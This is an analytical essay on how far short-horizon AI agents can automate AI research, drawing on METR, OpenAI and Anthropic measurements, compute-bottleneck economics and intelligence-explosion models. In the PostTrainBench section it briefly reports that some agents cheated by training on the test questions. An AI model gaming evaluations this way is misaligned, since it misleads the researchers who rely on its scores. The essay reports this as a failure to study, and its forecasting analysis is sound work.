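AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* gives reasons why models may be worse than people at long tasks. Developers mostly train models on short tasks, because these are cheap and easy to grade. AI Futures Project guesses that 90% of training tasks are next-token prediction and another 9% are simple programming problems or short essays. Nobody can have a model practise founding a company a billion times, and even a billion attempts at a ten-hour video game would take ten billion hours. People have had some practice at long tasks by adulthood, learn from fewer examples, and may also benefit from hundreds of millions of years of evolution.

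On the other hand, people don't seem to have a separate skill for each length of project. Mark Zuckerberg built Facebook over twenty years, one stage at a time, from programming the site to raising money and hiring. That took many ordinary skills and the ability to remember, plan, learn new skills and decide which to use. A system that learned these general abilities on shorter projects might manage much longer ones without practising on them.

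The essay draws a testable prediction from this idea, that task time horizons should grow faster than exponentially once AI systems have the general abilities. Going from one second to one day is about the same proportional increase as going from one year to 100,000 years, but the first jump probably takes many more new skills. *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential* lists a version of this argument alongside a more abstract one, that a superintelligence might have an infinite time horizon, which exponential growth can't reach in finite time. The abstract argument doesn't help forecasters much, because growth could stay exponential until horizons were far longer than any practical project.

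The time horizons METR measures doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, and Greenblatt puts the doubling time during 2025 at about 3.5 months. But METR suggested that the early part of this acceleration came from companies starting to train models specifically for long sequences of actions, which could be a one-time gain. Faster growth alone can't show whether general planning skills are replacing long practice.

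An agent could manage a project very well and still choose the wrong one. Planning skill helps it run 50 experiments in a sensible order, but doesn't help it predict which small improvement will still work in a frontier model.

### How a model might learn research taste

*Research taste* is skill at choosing which experiments to run and judging what their results imply. Greenblatt thinks that AI systems have poor taste and that their taste is improving more slowly than their general ability to act on their own. Poor taste was the biggest obstacle when he tried to automate small safety research projects. He often compensated by having the system investigate everything more thoroughly, which meant a lot of low-value work. Cotra lists research judgement and creativity among the skills where AI systems still lagged behind people in early 2026.

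People may learn taste partly from seeing how large projects turn out. A researcher who sees two frontier runs a year for ten years sees only 20 outcomes. A person might manage with so few, but current models probably couldn't. According to an essay from the Dwarkesh Podcast, an educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn a new programming language, whereas even pretrained models need a lot of data for each additional skill. If taste depends on these rare outcomes, short-horizon training will not be enough to automate choosing research directions.

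Developers could instead train a model to predict the results of small experiments. They would show it a recipe and a proposed change, ask for the probability that the change lowers the loss, then run the experiment and reward the model for giving a high probability to the actual result. With the three-minute speedrun program, one eight-chip machine could do up to 480 runs a day. The feedback would arrive within minutes, even though people may take years to acquire the skill.

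The results could be useful for training even when they are too noisy for a researcher to act on. If a change has a true gain of one standard deviation of run-to-run noise and each recipe gets one run, the better recipe wins about 76% of the time. The model then needs roughly 1 / (2 × 0.76 − 1)², or 3.7, times as many comparisons as it would if the better recipe always won. But the 32 runs that a researcher needs to settle one comparison could instead provide 16 noisy comparisons of different ideas, which would teach the model about as much as four reliable ones. A developer who wants to teach a model taste should therefore test more ideas and repeat each one less.

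Some evidence suggests that a model can use the records of small runs in this way, although it concerns numerical settings, not research ideas. TabPFN, the general-purpose model that Li and Liu tested, chose good settings from the records of Marin's small runs. But it needed early measurements from Marin's largest run to forecast the rest of that run well. Predicting small experiments accurately therefore doesn't guarantee good predictions about a large one.

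Developers could try to teach this separately, by asking a model to predict the results of medium-sized models from those of smaller ones. The *DataDecide* experiments would be suitable training material, because they include the losing options at every size. A model might learn from them which kinds of advantage usually disappear as models grow. This wouldn't help much with behaviour that first appears in models larger than any in the records.

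Models can also learn taste from the written record, which is already part of their pretraining. Cotra pointed out that there is an enormous amount of code to learn from, and that it contains much of the reasoning that went into it. A biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and experimentation behind its result. This is a good reason to expect AI to learn programming well. Research decisions may be harder to learn from code, since a finished program usually leaves out the many changes that were tried and failed.

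Published papers could even teach a model bad research taste, because many published gains disappear in re-tests, and a model that learned from the reported results would make predictions that are much too optimistic. A company's internal records would be better training material if they included failures and the reasons for each decision. Developers could show a model the records up to a certain date and have it predict the next result, without running new experiments.

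Greenblatt thinks taste currently improves mainly through pretraining and through reinforcement learning in the relevant field, and that it transfers poorly between fields. If it also transferred poorly from small experiments to large ones, training on thousands of small runs would produce a model with good taste only about small runs. But Greenblatt thinks transfer from cheaper tasks might not be very hard. Developers could also include some training episodes whose experiments cost many times more than running the agent.

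Short-horizon training seems likely to be enough for routine choices, such as which optimiser setting to test next, where results are plentiful and feedback is fast. The case is much weaker for choosing research directions whose benefits appear only in a frontier model.

### What would refute the argument

All four claims are at least partly empirical, although the first also depends on what counts as transformative.

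| Claim | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Faster AI research is enough | Research becomes several times faster for years, but AI systems still need vast amounts of data for each new job |
| Research breaks into short, measurable steps | Adding more agents stops helping on projects where a small team of people with an overview continues to make progress |
| Small results guide large decisions | Developers train rejected options at full size and often find them much better than the chosen ones |
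| Short-horizon training can teach the steps | Training a model to predict small experiments doesn't improve its predictions of larger ones |

A company could test the last claim fairly cheaply by training a model on its existing records of small experiments and holding out the large ones. A failure would count against this way of teaching taste, though another short-horizon method might still work. Testing whether results from small experiments guide decisions about large ones costs much more, because a developer has to do full-size runs of options it expects to perform worse.

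## What automated research agents have achieved so far

Agents now run thousands of short experiments, so researchers can check parts of this argument against results. In the simplest setup, researchers give an agent a training program and a score to improve, and let it keep trying.

### Karpathy's autoresearch

In March 2026 Karpathy released autoresearch, a small project in which a coding agent experiments on a language model overnight. The agent may edit one file, which contains the model and its training program. It may not touch a second file, which prepares the data and measures the result. A person writes the agent's instructions in ordinary English. The agent then repeats four steps:

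1. Edit the training file to try an idea.
2. Train for five minutes on one chip.
3. Measure the loss on held-out text, in bits per byte.
4. Keep the edit if the loss fell, and otherwise restore the previous version.

Measuring loss per byte of text instead of per token keeps results comparable when the agent changes the vocabulary. The loop completes about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 a night.

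Because each run has a fixed time, the agent can gain by making each step faster as well as by making the model learn more from each step. It therefore selects the recipe that works best in five minutes on that chip. In one session, the agent made an early gain by halving the batch size, which fits about twice as many steps into the run. A longer run on more chips would probably favour a larger batch.

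Karpathy also let an agent work on nanochat's 12-layer model for about two days. It tried around 700 changes, and about 20 of them lowered the loss. He then tested these on a 24-layer model, which has about eight times as many parameters outside the embeddings, and reported that all of them helped there too and that their benefits added up. Together they cut the time needed to match the largest GPT-2 by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

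If the 20 changes contributed equally, each saved about 0.6% of the training time. Karpathy had already tuned the program by hand, but several of the changes corrected oversights, such as a missing scaling factor in the attention mechanism and poorly chosen settings for the Adam optimizer. This is good evidence that a short loop can find real improvements, though the larger model was tiny by commercial standards.

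Some of the gains from such a loop are certain to be noise. In one session the agent changed the random seed from 42 to 137 and recorded an improvement of 0.0004 bits per byte. Suppose that none of 700 changes has any effect, and that luck alone determines each score. The first change then has a 1 in 2 chance of beating the baseline, the second has a 1 in 3 chance of beating both earlier scores, and so on. The expected number of accepted changes is

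1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/701 ≈ 6

Karpathy's agent found more than three times as many, and the test on the larger model provided a fresh check.

A lucky score also makes later progress harder, because the next change has to beat it. After 100 useless trials, the best score is about 2.5 standard deviations too good, so a change with a true gain of one standard deviation has only about a 7% chance of being accepted. Periodically retraining the current best version with new seeds would fix this, though it would take a few extra runs.

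### Controlled comparisons with people

METR's RE-Bench, published in 2024, was the first careful comparison of agents and people on open-ended machine learning research. It had seven problems, such as speeding up a program or finding a good scaling law. The human results came from 61 experts, who made 71 attempts of eight hours each. When both had two hours, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. The experts were slightly ahead at eight hours, and they scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts.

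The agents tried solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts, which helped most when time was short. The experts made better use of extra time. This fits the idea that the agents were good mainly at short tasks, though they were based on models that are now two years old.

In 2025, researchers at Meta turned 19 steps in the NanoGPT speedrun's history into a benchmark. In each task, an agent started with one record-setting program and had to reproduce the next improvement. Without hints, the agents recovered less than a fifth of the human speed-up, and even with detailed descriptions of the change they recovered less than half.

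PostTrainBench, from March 2026, gives an agent ten hours and one H100 to turn a pretrained model into a useful assistant. The best agent's models averaged about 23% on the tests, compared with 51% for the developers' own released versions, though the developers had far more time and computing power. Agents sometimes beat the developers' versions when the target was a single skill. One raised a small Google model's score on using software tools to 89%, compared with 67% for Google's version. Some agents also cheated, for example by training on the test questions, which is a risk when a loop keeps any change that raises the score.

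Agents do much better when the goal is to speed up existing code. Anthropic gives each new model a small training program to make faster. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic has estimated that a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The task is nearly ideal for short iteration cycles because the program's output is easy to check and every attempt gives a quick measurement.

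In another experiment from April 2026, Anthropic gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents the safety research problem of training a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. The score was the share of the gap that a method closed between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct labels. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap in seven days. The agents closed 97% in a further five days, using about 800 agent-hours and $18,000.

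The agents' best method closed 94% of the gap on new mathematics tasks but only 47% on new programming tasks. The agents had beaten people by a wide margin on the measure they could test quickly, but Anthropic found no statistically significant improvement when it tried the method on a full-size model, Claude Sonnet 4, with its production training system.

In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) used public evidence to estimate a 60% or higher chance of AI research without human involvement by the end of 2028. Public benchmarks probably make such research look somewhat closer than it is, because benchmark builders have to choose problems with a clear score.

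### What OpenAI and Anthropic measured

Companies can observe agents doing real research, on tasks that weren't selected for easy grading. In September 2026 OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday.

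Success rates on the tasks researchers gave these agents rose through the year, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

| Time the task would take a person | Unaided success, March 2026 | Unaided success, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Part of the rise may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate. For example, if agents succeed at 60% of easy tasks and 15% of hard ones, an increase in easy tasks from 20% to 70% of requests would raise overall success from 24% to 46.5% without any improvement in the agents. Researchers may also have moved on to harder requests as agents improved, which would hide some of the progress. OpenAI acknowledges that its mix of tasks changed, so the table can't show how much the agents improved.

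Success also varied a lot between kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents had a 79% success rate at monitoring runs but failed at 75% of complex tasks on inference code, the software that serves models to users. Software tasks are evidently not all easy for agents. Inference code has to work quickly and correctly across many chips, so checking a change may take much more than a few automatic tests.

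OpenAI found that a person had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months to July. But attendance fell at the office hours where teams helped researchers with failing experiments, and one team stopped holding them. The faults that researchers brought to these sessions can delay an experiment by days, so removing them could shorten turnaround times even if training takes as long as before.

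By October, the average researcher's agents were running for a combined total of about 46 hours a day, equivalent to about two agents working around the clock. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. Interviewees nevertheless criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about low-quality output, according to The Rundown AI.

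Using a broader measure, Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The estimate weights tasks by how long they would take people, so a decision that takes an hour counts for little even if it determines how a team spends the next three months. It also relies partly on ratings by Claude. The 26% can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 46%, which is a success rate on tasks that researchers chose to delegate.

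Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers contributed eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

None of these measures shows how much faster the models themselves are improving. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tries to measure this. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and AI use, and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR took no payment from Anthropic.

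Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the team was not unanimous.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The estimates in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) vary with the method used.

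| Analysis | Rate since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other reasonable choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from other developers | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions about how difficult the benchmark tasks are. METR suggests that the lower figure for all developers could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors. An unusually slow period before October 2025 would also make the later rise look larger than it was.

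Newer, unreleased internal models also make a lasting change in the trend more likely. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, someone could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate.

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current increase, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the rate of progress has doubled, that share means AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times its earlier level. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest cause, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus.

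In informal polls, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as negative.

A twelvefold gain in personal speed could still be compatible with a doubling of overall progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the relationship. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training computation. Let a be the rate at which algorithms contribute and c the rate at which computation does. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, by a factor x, then doubling total progress requires

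x × a + c = 2 × (a + c)

which gives x = 2 + c/a. If the two contribute equally, algorithmic progress has to triple. If algorithms contribute twice as much, it has to rise 2.5-fold.

Finding better algorithms takes labour and experiments. Cotra assumes they matter equally, so that the rate of algorithmic progress is proportional to √(labour × experiment computation). With computation unchanged, tripling the rate of progress then takes nine times as much effective labour. Allowing for uncertainty gives a range of about 4 to 9 times as much. Improvements become harder to find as research continues, which raises the central estimate to around 10 times.

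That is close to the employees' own figure, but the agreement only weakly supports either number, because the result depends heavily on labour's assumed exponent. Tripling algorithmic progress would take 5.2 times the labour if the exponent were two-thirds instead of one-half, and 27 times if it were one-third.

METR found no bottleneck that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year. Readers can't check this, because Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks, the estimates of algorithmic progress, and most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Anthropic's reason, that the details could help other developers go faster, is plausible, but the published case for a doubling rests largely on one benchmark index and METR's judgement. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, and Brinsa note that METR also lacked unrestricted access to internal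 systems and did not try the unreleased models.

The redactions matter because Anthropic's public statements had been more cautious than its private ones. In August it said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. According to Brinsa, its private report put the central estimate just below a twofold speedup and considered a higher figure plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

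### Naam's critique of task time horizons

Benchmarks suggest that agents can complete much longer tasks than they manage in AI companies' internal data. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares agents' time horizons, the task lengths at which they succeed 80% of the time. It converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into estimated METR horizons, which for the same models were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. The gap widened between June and October 2026 because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the forecasts.

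The October success rates can be used for a rough check. This check assumes that the two groups of tasks last 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints of their ranges on a logarithmic scale. An S-shaped curve of the kind METR uses, drawn through the two success rates, gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. Naam's own figures imply an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes.

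The 50% horizon is much longer than the 80% horizon because success falls slowly as tasks get longer. Doubling a task's length lowers the success rate by only 11 percentage points, so agents reach 80% only on much shorter tasks. This suggests that length isn't the main reason agents fail. Vague instructions or missing context could spoil a short task almost as easily as a long one.

Naam's addendum addresses three objections. One is that some delegated tasks are impossible, which limits the success rate of any agent or person. The table shows the same rough calculation with a share of impossible tasks removed from both groups.

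| Share of tasks that are impossible | 80% horizon on the rest |
|---|---|
| None | 16 minutes |
| 15% | 33 minutes |
| 30% | 77 minutes |

The benchmark-based estimate for the same models is about 6.6 hours. Even if 30% of the tasks were impossible, that estimate would still be about five times the internal horizon. Impossible tasks could therefore explain much of the gap, but probably not all of it.

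A second objection is that the Epoch Capabilities Index may be the wrong starting point. Naam converted the benchmark horizons from another index, and a small conversion error could become a large error in hours. A third objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Outsiders can't test this because Anthropic hasn't published comparable success rates, and Naam criticises the company for that.

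Naam's comparison is strong evidence that a benchmark horizon doesn't measure the length of research task an agent can reliably complete at work. It is weaker evidence about how much agents speed up research, since researchers can choose what to delegate and step in when something goes wrong.

Better benchmarks may not close the gap soon. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's evidence on public models on 20 November and concluded that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure. Longer tasks make measurement expensive. If METR paid three people to attempt each of 50 tasks that take 40 hours, it would need 6,000 hours of skilled work, and the tasks might soon be too easy for stronger models.

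Faster progress on benchmarks may not carry over to work that is harder to measure. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three metrics, which mostly cover programming and mathematics. Developers can check answers automatically in these fields and have trained models heavily on them. Progress on another test, WeirdML V2, had not clearly accelerated, but the test had too little early data to rule out a change.

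### Whether short-horizon skill has been enough

These results support the part of the argument about speeding up human researchers. OpenAI's agents still do little planning and fail at more than half of their two-to-four-hour tasks, yet researchers use them heavily. At Anthropic, AI has probably contributed to a large acceleration. The evidence about the agents and the evidence of acceleration come from different companies, so they don't directly show that agents with a two-hour horizon can double the rate of progress.

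A simple calculation shows why an unreliable agent can still be useful. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, and giving it to an agent and checking the result takes 20 minutes. If the agent succeeds 46% of the time and the researcher does the work herself whenever it fails, the average cost is

0.33 + 0.54 × 3 = 1.95 hours

She finishes about 1.5 times as many tasks. At 90% success, the time per task would fall to 0.63 hours, and she would finish nearly five times as many. Reliability on short tasks could therefore matter more than success on longer ones.

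When experiments take less time to implement, people also change which ones they run. Brinsa reports that one Anthropic researcher told METR that the team used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that AI had led the team to try far more of them. AI that can do short tasks can speed up research in this way even if people still choose all the ideas.

The evidence that agents can replace that choice is weaker. OpenAI's interviewees said that people came up with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. Bot Mutiny reports METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers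 described early signs that it soon might.

Success rates on delegated tasks don't measure how well agents choose what to work on, because a person has already judged each task worth doing. A more useful measure would be how often agents' ideas pass each stage from a small test to a full training run, compared with people's ideas. Companies that keep records of their experiments could calculate this, though the final stages would produce only a few results a year.

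## How far experiment time and compute limit automated research

Even if agents could do all the human work in AI research quickly and cheaply, they would still have to wait for training runs to finish and share a limited number of chips. How much this limits them depends partly on whether extra labour can reduce the waiting.

*Amdahl's law*, a rule from computer engineering, gives the simplest estimate. If people's work takes up a share p of an iteration cycle and becomes s times as fast, the whole cycle becomes faster by a factor of

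1 / (1 − p + p/s)

Suppose a research cycle takes 10 hours, with 6 hours of people's work and 4 hours of machine time. If the work becomes ten times as fast, the cycle takes 0.6 + 4 = 4.6 hours, so it is only about 2.2 times as fast. Even if the work took no time, the cycle would still take 4 hours, which is 2.5 times as fast.

This assumes that researchers keep running the same experiments. With more labour they could design smaller experiments or think harder about which ones to run.

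| What else changes when work becomes ten times as fast | Calculation | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 / (0.6 + 4) | 2.2 |
| A smaller test needs a quarter of the machine time | 10 / (0.6 + 1) | 6.3 |
| Better choices make half of the experiments unnecessary | 2 × 10 / (0.6 + 4) | 4.3 |
| Both | 2 × 10 / (0.6 + 1) | 12.5 |

Savings like these are realistic for some questions. Koh and colleagues' rBridge, for example, ranked data sets with at most a hundredth of the computation that other measures needed. But if the smaller test is wrong more often, its errors offset part of the savings. Suppose the full test picks the better of two options 95% of the time and the smaller one 80%, and a wrong choice loses as much as a right one gains. The net gain per decision then falls from 0.90 to 0.60, and the speed-up in the second row falls from 6.3 to 4.2.

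Labour can also prepare more experiments to run in parallel, if there are chips to run them on.

### Labour and compute as substitutes

Economists describe the same problem with a production function, a formula that relates output to inputs. A common one for research is

research effort = [γ × compute^ρ + (1 − γ) × labour^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Compute here means experiment compute, and γ sets how much it matters relative to labour. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. At σ = 0, extra labour is useless without extra compute. When σ is below 1, the two are complements, and adding labour cannot raise research effort past a certain limit. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute.

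Amdahl's law is the special case σ = 0.5. The table uses γ = 0.4, to match the 10-hour cycle, and keeps compute fixed.

| Elasticity (σ) | Effort with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 3.4 | 8.3 | 39 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 16 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 5.6 | 46 | No limit |

Most of the rows are fairly close together with ten times the labour, but the elasticity matters much more with a hundred times. How far the elasticity is below 1 also matters, because at 0.8 the ceiling is so high that research could speed up enormously before reaching it.

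Compute also limits automated labour, because agents run on chips. OpenAI reported that in mid-August 2026 its median researcher was using more than $600 of agent computation a day at list prices, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. A company with a fixed number of chips has to divide them between running agents and running the agents' experiments.

### Whitfill and Wu's two estimates

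Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity from companies' past choices. They asked whether better software alone, with a fixed number of chips, could lead to an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster.

Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries. If a company trying to minimise costs can easily replace labour with compute, it should respond by using much more compute per researcher. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage by which the ratio of compute to labour rises when the price of labour rises 1% relative to compute. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58 from 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. This estimate suggests that labour and compute are strong substitutes.

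They then changed one assumption, supposing that what matters is the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of its best models, rather than raw compute. As those models grow, each such experiment costs more, even though each operation gets cheaper. Under this assumption, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more near-frontier experiments.

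The choice between these versions matters a great deal for an intelligence explosion. In Whitfill and Wu's model, algorithms improve at a rate proportional to

quality^φ × (research effort)^λ

The parameter φ describes whether improvements get easier or harder to find as algorithms improve, and λ is at most 1 because parallel efforts partly duplicate each other. Better algorithms let the company run more copies of its AI researchers on the same chips, which increases labour. Suppose φ is 0.5 and λ is 0.7. If σ is above 1, growth accelerates without limit when φ + λ exceeds 1, as it does here (1.2). If σ is exactly 1, only labour's share of the effort counts. With γ = 0.4, that share is 0.6, so the sum is 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.92 and growth slows down. If σ is below 1, growth can keep accelerating only if φ alone exceeds 1. If φ did exceed 1, a fixed team of people could also have caused an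 explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

I would not put much weight on either number.

 

Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute, a ratio that The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. An error in that ratio would affect the results only if the error varied. The assumption also holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant at each company, although the second version is meant to measure the effect of that number. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate in particular "could be badly wrong". The second regression fits the data very closely, but mostly because training compute appears on both sides of the equation.

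In Whitfill and Wu's second version, how much smaller than a frontier run an experiment can be and still extrapolate reliably may matter more than the elasticity. If experiments a thousandth of the size are enough, a company can run a thousand informative experiments with the compute of one frontier run. Whitfill and Wu treat this factor as fixed. If automated researchers got better at extrapolating, they would in effect gain near-frontier experiments without more chips. But if the most valuable techniques show their benefit only at scale, as Gundlach and colleagues argue, the factor could be low and hard to raise for the most important decisions.

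Later papers have done more to clarify the question than to improve the estimate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* separates four possible bottlenecks: human labour, experiment compute, the compute that runs the agents, and the compute that trains new models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites Whitfill and Wu's work as a reason to think experiments could hold back progress, but leaves experiment compute out of its model. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the evidence mixed and concludes that the limited data rule out a software-driven explosion if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier runs grow, but that nobody knows whether they do.

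### The reply to Cotra

The objection that compute is the real limit predates these estimates. When Cotra argued in 2022 that automating most machine learning research would be transformative, one commenter replied that this assumed human labour was the main bottleneck by a large factor. The commenter thought compute constrained even many small experiments and was a major constraint on research at the largest scale.

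As evidence, the commenter cited MATH and MMLU, two of the benchmarks that had made progress look surprisingly fast. Their record scores came from combining fairly simple and mostly unoriginal techniques with enormous amounts of compute. Without any people in the process, the commenter wrote, "the computers still only go as far as they go". Labour does limit work that improves the computers' performance, such as designing hardware and writing specialised code for large-scale training. But companies keep much of that code private, so a model has less of it to learn from.

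This was a reasonable reading of progress in 2022, but it fits recent progress less well. Anthropic credits better algorithms for much of the recent improvement in its models, but finding those algorithms also took experiments, so this doesn't show that labour was the bottleneck. Anthropic's employees reported a much larger speed-up in their own work than METR estimated for overall progress. A compute limit could explain the gap, but so could exaggerated self-reports, and METR found no obvious bottleneck.

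### Whether retraining time blocks rapid self-improvement

Even with plenty of experiment compute, a new idea may not make the agents themselves more capable until the company trains a new model. If every generation takes three months to train, self-improvement seems limited to one generation every three months.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, has argued that retraining would slow automated AI research without stopping it from accelerating. The main reason is that better algorithms can shorten the training run as well as improve the model. If each generation of research made training four times as efficient, the developer could use a factor of two to train a better model and the other factor of two to finish in half the time.

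| Training time | First four runs | Total for ten generations |
|---|---|---|
| Every run takes 3 months | 3, 3, 3, 3 months | 30 months |
| Each run takes half as long as the last | 3, 1.5, 0.75, 0.375 months | 6 months |
| The same, but no run takes less than half a month | 3, 1.5, 0.75, 0.5 months | 8.75 months |

The example uses invented numbers and leaves out the research between runs. It also assumes another fourfold gain in each generation, and finding those gains may be the hardest part. Still, it shows that a three-month run today doesn't imply a three-month cycle later. Faster algorithmic progress also makes shorter runs more economical, and developers can improve an existing model without repeating pretraining.

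Fixed delays are harder to remove. A company still has to evaluate each model, find out why a run failed and check that the new model is safe to use. If these steps take a month, they soon take longer than the training.

Besides compute and retraining, tasks that people still have to do may limit automated research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites a study by Davidson and colleagues in which automating both software and hardware research fast enough could in principle cause an intelligence explosion despite such tasks. The study allows the supply of chips to grow, so it doesn't establish what happens when the supply is fixed.

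### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, combines these limits in a simulation called the AI Futures Model. Coding labour and experiment compute together determine how many experiments a company can run, and research taste determines how much it learns from each one. In the model, adding coders without adding chips soon brings little benefit, but better taste still makes every experiment more useful.

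The model appears to have underestimated how much AI speeds up research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that METR's findings imply that AI had sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecast had put the probability of such a large speed-up by November 2026 below 4%. They reached no strong conclusion about the reason. Experiment compute may limit research less than the model assumed, or AI systems may have improved faster than it predicted.

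They then kept only the simulated histories that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up. In those histories, the median date for a *superhuman AI researcher* was February 2027. That milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. A simpler extrapolation of research taste gave July or September 2027. Both methods depend on METR's estimate, which is very uncertain.

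A commenter on AI Futures Project's site objects to treating taste as a general skill that grows with a model's capability. The commenter describes taste as a learned sense of which experiments will be informative, which a system can acquire only from the results of its own or other people's experiments. The commenter adds that taste goes out of date as models grow, and tentatively guesses that most of it is lost after roughly a thousandfold change in scale. If so, compute still limits taste, because maintaining it takes a steady supply of experiments. An author of the model replied that tracking how taste is gained and lost would probably not change the results much.

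The guess about scale may matter less than it seems. The AI Futures Model projects that compute will grow by about 180% a year, so a thousandfold increase would take almost seven years. The rarity of frontier results is a more serious problem for learning taste.

ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, built a variant of the model that shows how much the forecast depends on taste. It separates two skills. *Transfer* is the share of a small-scale gain that survives at full scale, and *validity* is how well the measured gain matches what the developer actually wants. If AI systems improve equally quickly at both, the variant gives June 2027 for AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. If they improve at validity only a sixth as fast, the date moves to February 2029. ronbodkin assumes that transfer is the easier skill because developers can measure it. That seems right in principle,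 but measuring it takes large runs, so it could turn out to be slow to learn as well.

### OpenAI's restriction on Astra

Two events in 2026 provide some evidence from outside the models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reports that in August the company found preliminary signs that Astra, its strongest model at the time, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattack skills in OpenAI's safety rules. From 7 August, researchers could run Astra only in higher-security environments.

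Over the following week, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, and the number allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. These percentages imply that the other models started with almost three times as many chips as the Astra-class models, and that the total fell by about 2%.

Researchers evidently had other experiments ready to run, as one would expect at a company with more ideas for experiments than chips to run them. This suggests that restricting one model does little to reduce the total amount of experimentation. OpenAI similarly concluded that when new controls block one use of compute, it will go to other uses.

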